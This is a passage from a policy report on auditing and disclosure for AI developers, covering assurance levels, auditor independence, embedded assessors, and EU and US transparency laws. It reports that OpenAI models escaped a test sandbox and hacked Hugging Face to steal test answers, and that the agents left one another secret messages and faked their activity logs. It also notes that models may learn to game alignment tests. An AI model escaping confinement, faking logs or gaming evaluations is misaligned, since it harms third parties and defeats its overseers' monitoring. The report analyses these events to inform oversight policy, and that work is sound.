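A defender of self-certification could argue from the same seven cases that disclosure worked. OpenAI and xAI published the evidence against themselves. Nolan was able to report the allegation against OpenAI five days after the company released its model, without a leak, lawsuit or request for records. DWP eventually published unfavourable figures about its model and promised to retrain it. An organisation determined to deceive would have done none of this. A duty to publish also costs far less than an inspectorate, and outsiders do the checking for free.

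Publication may have changed xAI's behaviour. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent on the honesty test, just under the limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded. xAI may have trained the new model to be more honest, tuned it to pass the test, or been lucky.

The delays in finding these problems are a good argument for publication. Critics needed less than a week when the developer had published both documents, but months or years in most of the other cases. Disclosure only helped find the problem, however. OpenAI and xAI faced no known official consequences, and both later wrote legal frameworks that are harder to contradict.

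The argument also doesn't cover the Swedish agency, Tesla, Evolv or Microsoft, because other people had to bring out the evidence against them.

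## How audits should be designed

An audit could have produced much of this evidence earlier, without a leak or a lawsuit. But hiring an outsider is not enough, since Evolv hired one and then had the worst finding removed from the published report. An audit's value depends on what standard the auditor checks against, what they are allowed to see, who picks and pays them, who controls the published text, and how soon the findings go out of date.

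### What the auditor checks against

If a developer promises only to keep risks "acceptable", as OpenAI and xAI now do, an auditor can confirm little more than that somebody at the company judged them acceptable. A company with two safety frameworks, like Anthropic, could also choose to be audited against the thinner one.

Some AI evaluators share this worry. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside review but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She points out that companies do not make standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only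 because training taught it to game them.

Her objection is strong against an audit that declares a model safe, but weaker against one that checks facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify what a company says and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Verification doesn't require an agreed theory of AI risk. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it reported, switched on the monitoring it described, and released the version it tested.

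In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read the Safety Advisory Group's records and reported what evidence OpenAI had that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But the auditor could not have settled what the framework's ambiguous table meant. When a rule has two reasonable readings, the auditor should report the ambiguity as a finding and give the result under each one.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Ideally the auditor would write down the questions, the measures and the pass mark before seeing any results, as many scientists do, so that nobody can adjust the criteria afterwards.

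These proposals are for the most advanced developers. For more ordinary systems, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions, a table of good practices for each stage of a system's life and a template for the final report. These cover both how an organisation built a system and how well it works, because either can mislead on its own. A welfare agency might follow a careful procedure and still end up with an unfair model, or it might have good results today but no way of noticing when they get worse.

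Kim and colleagues tested their framework on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and they interviewed six experts. The framework revealed problems specific to each system, but its designers applied it themselves, so this is early evidence. They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include someone from another department of the same organization.

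Audits can also become formulaic, and an auditor who fills in the same form for every client may end up certifying only that the paperwork exists. Standards for management systems carry this risk because they concern the organisation more than its product. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about ISO 27001, a widely used standard for information security. It covers how a company manages security, but an AI model can behave differently after certification when it meets inputs that nobody tested. Similarly, Autischer and colleagues say that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for managing AI, does not show that any particular system complies with the EU's AI Act.

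### What the auditor may see

An auditor who only reads documents can miss problems that appear when a system runs. In an emotion-recognition experiment, Autischer and colleagues discovered the system's low confidence in its answers only when they rebuilt it and ran it. After they redesigned the model and gave it better data, its average confidence rose from 27 to 79 per cent, and its accuracy from 54 to 68 per cent.

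The low confidence may be less alarming than it sounds. The researchers trained the first version with a method that rewards the right pattern of outputs and ignores their size, so its confidence scores may partly reflect scaling rather than real doubt. Checking this requires running the system, and someone who had only the documents would not have known to check.

Developers can miss problems when they test their own systems. Autischer and colleagues found that their improved system was right for nearly 70 per cent of white faces and 62 per cent of African-American ones, and judged this gap acceptable. They also used software to label the faces by race, gender and age, so any labelling errors would carry over into the fairness analysis. An outside auditor might have challenged both choices.

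Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit of a frontier developer can establish. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
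| 2. Moderate | Months; logs, safety documents, interviews and partial access to the system's workings | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
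| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be practical by the middle of the year, and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well, but their employers would benefit if more assessments were done.

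At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. If Tesla had told such an auditor that it never received the crash data, the auditor would probably have written that down. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, so they might have asked to search Tesla's servers.

An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose main product is well controlled but whose staff use a riskier model internally. One of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had not been released, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. A model can also become more dangerous if its developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

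A Level 1 audit would be far too expensive for a small firm like the hypothetical Larkfield, which sells software for shortlisting job applicants. In a cheaper audit, an outsider could take one figure from the company's declaration, such as the gap in results between men and women, and measure it again on a customer's data. This would test the claim that buyers rely on, though it would not assess the firm as a whole.

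### Whether access endangers secrets

Developers have reason to worry about giving outside auditors access. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor with copies of a developer's secrets would give them another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

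Auditors can often examine confidential information without taking it away. They can work at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer supplies and monitors, and only a few of them need to see the most sensitive material. Companies already limit access this way in takeovers, when a small "clean team" studies a rival's confidential records and keeps them from the managers who could exploit them.

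Software can also let a tester evaluate a model without seeing it or showing the developer the tests. Hiding the tests stops the developer from training its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that does this by running the evaluation inside protected hardware, but only on small models that are not in commercial use.

Some risk remains, because every extra person with access could leak something or be hacked. But an audit team is small compared with the workforce a developer already trusts. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff.

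A developer may still refuse to show an auditor something. Financial auditors treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to qualify or withhold their opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar conclusions. At a minimum, auditors should tell readers what they asked for and did not get. If Microsoft's first reviewers had done so, readers of its May 2025 statement would have known that nobody had looked at what the Israeli military was storing.

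### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how audits should be designed comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The government there required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

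The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. These plants could no longer pick their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

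Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

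The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. But repeat measurements can be effective even if they are fairly rare. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers recheck one reading in five at random, they have an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of the false ones.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the claim being audited. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could similarly repeat xAI's honesty test, DWP's comparison of age groups or a trial of a weapons scanner, if someone had kept the relevant version of the system. Nobody can do this for a judgement that risks are "acceptable", because two competent auditors might honestly disagree about it.

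Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign among them at random. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations can assess them, so random assignment would change little and might give a developer an auditor without the right skills. It would work better for hiring tools or credit scoring, where there are many more systems and the tests are more routine.

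The plants in Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish them, so honest audits gave them a reason to clean up. Independent AI auditors might report just as honestly and have no effect if no regulator can act on their findings.

Even so, the evidence from Gujarat is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want research on other ways of paying auditors to make progress by the end of 2026. For audits at levels 3 and 4, they would forbid payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They also want auditors not to depend on one client. Other professions become concerned when a single client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income, but an auditor specialising in frontier AI would almost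 certainly exceed that.

An evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and decides what it may see. An evaluator that needs continued access has a reason not to upset the company that grants it. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, METR falls awkwardly between a body that the audited company pays and one that someone else appoints and gives enforceable rights.

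Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that if an auditor uses an AI model from the same family as the one under review, both models may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a proportion *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. Both then miss a share of *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If each misses one fault in five and the misses are uncorrelated, both miss 4 per cent of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 per cent. With perfect correlation, both miss 20 per cent, the same share as with no auditor.

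Adding more copies of an AI auditor barely helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are less useful than two independent auditors, and no number of copies would be more useful than two. A person or an unrelated system should therefore repeat the checks on which the conclusion depends.

Some assessments of AI companies already use the company's own AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may have caught weak arguments, but its review cannot count as independent. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for its own assessment and used it mostly to analyse data. That saves money, but any important result needs checking by other means.

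### Who decides what the public reads

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would become an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with long-term access to a developer's internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish information that would help attackers or competitors. METR would see that information and publish its conclusions. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto a report.

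METR had worked with Anthropic on much weaker terms before that. METR's (2026) pre-release assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". The research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper.

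| | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Misalignment review (October) | Acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The model for ten working days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | The internal version of the August risk report | Eleven weeks of access, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could review and edit it | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
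| Result | METR approved the final text | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could leave people less time to notice and fix problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

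METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

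The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was an understatement. A reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to the line or that the company was unsure which side it was on. The line also mattered. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

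Finding this discrepancy required someone who could read both versions of the report and was free to say that they differed. An outsider could not have found it by comparing published documents.

The redactions are harder to accept. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for allowing the investigation but wished it had redacted less, and backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

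The evidence left in the public report is weaker than METR's conclusion. The report's main measure, a combined score from many benchmarks, shows Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. Readers cannot use the redacted evidence to choose between these explanations, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR was willing to publish something unwelcome, but readers still cannot check the conclusion themselves.

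Deeper access will often make redactions necessary. The October review needed none, partly because METR had seen so little. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened or redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator.

The published version should at least state what is missing. METR's November report lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

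A company should also be able to correct mistakes without erasing the record of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. It recommended the original review to readers, which let them see what the company had first written.

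OpenAI followed Anthropic in mid-November, announcing agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company said that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Four assessors are less likely than one to miss a problem, but only if their scopes overlap. Otherwise, every finding still depends on one team. An agreed scope also falls short of level 3, where auditors may examine anything that worries them.

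### When a finding expires

Within days of an audit, a developer may change its model, its filters or the tools the model can use. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks to match the pace of change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the system's behavior for changes. Each certificate would specify the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse when either changed materially.

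The industry has no agreed definition of "materially". If every small adjustment ended a certificate, few AI products would hold one for long. But developers who decide for themselves will tend to find that nothing important has changed. Google first responded to questions about its updated Deep Think mode by saying that the old evaluations still applied. When issuing a certificate, the auditor should therefore specify in it which changes would end it, such as a rise of a set number of points on a named test, and later decide whether those changes have occurred.

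Slow audits can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, that gap represents more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace. The review is still good evidence of whether the August report was accurate, but it is not reliable evidence about the models Anthropic was using by November.

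Assessments of less advanced systems need expiry dates too. DWP's full assessment of its model for Universal Credit advances ends in March 2025, and the department has since promised to retrain the model. If the assessment had an expiry date, MPs would know whether they could still rely on it.

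## What developers and deployers should have to disclose

What an organisation should disclose depends on who will receive it. An embedded assessor can read records that a company could not safely publish. Parents in Sweden and head teachers in Utica had no assessor working for them, but a few plain facts would have helped them a great deal.

| Recipient | What they should get | What it would have exposed sooner | What it would probably miss |
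|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Each promise beside the test result and the version tested | xAI's release above its own limit; the poor results that Evolv and DWP left out | Anything the organisation never measured |
| A regulator | Full reports, prompt notice of incidents, and the company's reading of any unclear rule | OpenAI's reading of its safety framework | Problems that nobody recorded |
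| An auditor | The system itself and the raw records | Microsoft's blind spot; Tesla's overlooked crash data | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Affected people | Notice that a system was used, the main reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it | Needless checks on individual benefit claimants | Patterns across groups |

Requiring companies to publish their findings works best when those findings plainly conflict with a stated rule. If xAI had been required to print its honesty limit next to the model's score, readers of the model card would have seen the problem on the day of release. The same requirement would have helped less with Microsoft, whose reviewers hadn't looked at the stored files and so had no finding to publish.

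OpenAI's disputed interpretation needed review by a regulator, but the company explained it only at release, when it was too late for anyone to object. A requirement to notify the state of such interpretations before release would at least have started the dispute earlier.

Individual notices are weak evidence of discrimination. A 60-year-old claimant who learns that a model flagged her can't tell from that whether it flags people her age far more often than 40-year-olds. But she can complain, and a charity that hears from many people like her can ask for the figures by age.

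### What European and British rules require

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to compile a technical file. Under Annex IV, the file must describe the system's design, its training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and how the system was tested, including how potentially discriminatory effects were measured. It must also include signed and dated test reports. The developer must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request.

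Each entry in the public register gives the system's purpose, a short account of its inputs and logic, and a copy of the developer's declaration of conformity, but no test results. If the imaginary firm Larkfield sold its hiring software in Europe, a journalist could download its declaration but not the fairness analysis behind it. Adding a one-page summary of results would take developers little work, because they must already have the results on file.

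The register has other gaps. Entries on police and migration systems go into a section that only the authorities can read. Public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use, but private employers need not, so a rejected applicant could find Larkfield's product in the register without learning that the employer had used it. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

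Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments, which postponed the high-risk duties, are now in force. The amendments also let small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical file, according to a legislative alert from BILL.

The European Commission wanted to end the registration of AI systems whose developers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection bodies warned this would undermine accountability and public trust. Lawmakers kept the registration but reduced the information required. Keeping it was the right choice, because without an entry nobody outside the company would know there was an exemption to question.

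Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is mandatory for central government departments under policy rather than legislation. Departments describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it, but they need not publish error rates for different groups. The register does not cover private companies, and it is voluntary for most local councils.

### California's and New York's rules

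California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The disclosures also give the state evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

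The comparison below draws on the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
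| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| What the public sees of incident reports | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | An anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No section on them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

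New York's version is better on most of these points. It also lets a new state office make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so officials could fill gaps without waiting for the legislature.

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public-records laws. California's lawmakers reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Some reports will describe flaws that attackers could use. But a blanket exemption also covers reports that are years old and harmless, and it blocks the kind of records request that outsiders used to obtain DWP's analysis and Evolv's full test report.

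SB 53's whistleblower rules might make up for some of this. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

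Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who SB 53 protects. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer like Devin Kim would probably have qualified if the law had been in force when xAI fired him. A salesperson who noticed that customers were getting an untested version would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to a journalist, as Microsoft's insiders did.

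Disclosure matters because the state receives little other information. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026. Researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

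Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

The public therefore learned of the incident from the victim and then from OpenAI's voluntary statement. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

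SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or a catastrophe. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if three conditions hold.

1. The model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable in July, since the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The case has grown stronger. METR later reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.
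2. It did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception or escape, so this condition is probably met.
3. The behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the harm was so limited. On the other side, SB 53's own list of routes to catastrophe includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and this incident involved both.

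Snow's conclusion was defensible when he gave it, but METR's findings weakened it. The rule's design is a bigger problem than his reading of it. Under the rule, self-certification includes deciding whether there is anything to report, because a developer must first decide that its model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, which are questions an investigation should answer.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but the state will hear least about near misses, when it could still act to prevent harm.

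The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list details an investigator would want, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

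That last question matters because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission, but only for 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

Investigations under other laws could produce far more information than an SB 53 report. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion and any earlier intrusions. In their letter, they said the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's Attorney General has also opened an investigation. However, these inquiries started only because the incident was already public.

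### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, in a request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

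This would fix a weakness in SB 53, which ties its public reports to a model's release, whereas these models did their damage during a test. But the wording is about monitoring and does not specify whom the developer would have to tell. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a plainer rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's definition of an incident would also exclude cases where a model deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems.

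*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports some suspicion of OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might still be needed. Lawmakers could limit that burden by applying the costly duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold SB 53 already uses, while short incident reports would cost developers of any size little.

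A better trigger would be a fact that a developer can establish quickly, such as a model entering a system without permission, so that nobody would have to judge whether the model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar trade-off, with brief reports for a wide range of incidents and detailed reports for a narrower range. A company could send a simple notice while it contained the problem, then explain the rest later.

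Lawmakers had not settled the matter by the end of October. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers at a hearing on SB 53 promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session.

### Whether binding rules make companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. The clearest example is the thin compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, a law it had endorsed. Anthropic kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, including practices the law doesn't require.

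Anthropic's conduct since then complicates the objection. In February 2026 it loosened the voluntary policy too, dropping its promise to pause development. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competition rather than legal liability, telling TIME that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. xAI kept its honesty threshold in the first framework it wrote for SB 53 and did not remove it until six months later.

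The law probably explains why Anthropic wrote a second, less detailed document, but not why the more detailed one became weaker, so repealing the duty would not bring back the pause.

The objection is still a good reason to base disclosure duties on facts more than promises. A developer can avoid breaking a threshold by not setting one, but it is harder to avoid stating which version it tested, what the scores were, which safeguards were switched on and what went wrong. The developer could still run fewer tests, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report risk assessments rewards companies for skipping them unless the law sets a minimum. The independent expert body that Gallagher favours could write that minimum.

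SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by putting its voluntary commitments in a separate document. Anthropic could probably break its voluntary policy without breaking the law, but it could not legally tell the public it was still following the policy when it knew it wasn't.

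### Source code in Spain and a trial in Amsterdam

Governments have fewer commercial secrets than AI companies, and two European cases show how differently they can open a system to scrutiny.

Spain uses a program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit newsroom, found that the program was turning down some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts backed it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. The court held that neither ground automatically outweighed the public's right to know how the state applies the law by computer.

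The code is very useful because BOSCO follows fixed rules, so a programmer can compare each rule with the legislation and find the mistake. The same ruling would have revealed less about DWP's model, because its behaviour comes from training data and reading its code would not show how often it flagged each age group. It also took Civio seven years to win, while households kept applying.

Amsterdam sought outside scrutiny of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before relying on it. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the idea. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged too many people who were not Dutch. The city adjusted the training data and tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was little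 better than caseworkers at picking cases. The city abandoned the model and later shared it and its test results with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

For a trained model, Amsterdam's approach is much better. Outsiders could see how the model performed on different groups, and the city could still easily change its mind. But Amsterdam did this voluntarily, and an agency as secretive as Sweden's would not. A law could require any agency to publish trial results for each group before it uses a model to select people for investigation.

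### Secrets, security and gaming

The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters cheat is stronger for some details than for others. If an agency published the exact inputs and cut-off scores, a fraudster could adjust an application to avoid being flagged. Knowing that a model flags older people more often is far less useful, since a fraudster who applies in their own name cannot easily change their age. DWP blacked out its results by age in 2024, then published fuller ones in 2025. If publishing them was safe in 2025, it was probably safe a year earlier. The argument also weakens once an agency retires a model, as Sweden's did in 2025.

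Security concerns more often justify delaying disclosure than withholding information permanently. OpenAI should not have had to describe the flaw in its sandbox before anyone could repair it, but disclosing the date of the intrusion and the number of systems affected would not have helped an attacker.

Trade secret claims are the hardest to judge from outside, because only the company knows what a rival could learn from a document. SB 53 has a sensible procedure for published documents. A developer may black out passages, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The Attorney General could then compare the two versions in a dispute. New York's law has the same rule, and Europe could adopt it for summaries of the technical file. DWP and the Swedish agency should face a stricter test, since neither sells its model and the people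 these models flag cannot claim benefits elsewhere.

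## What regulators need in order to check

A disclosure rule achieves little if nobody notices when companies ignore it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use it. Two later studies examined how well the law worked.

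The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex, which is the share of that group the software selects divided by the share for the group with the highest share. For version 2.4 of the invented Larkfield software, the ratio for women would be 0.61 (19 per cent divided by 31 per cent). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post the 0.61 and keep using the software, although it might lose a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

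### Why a missing audit was not proof of a breach

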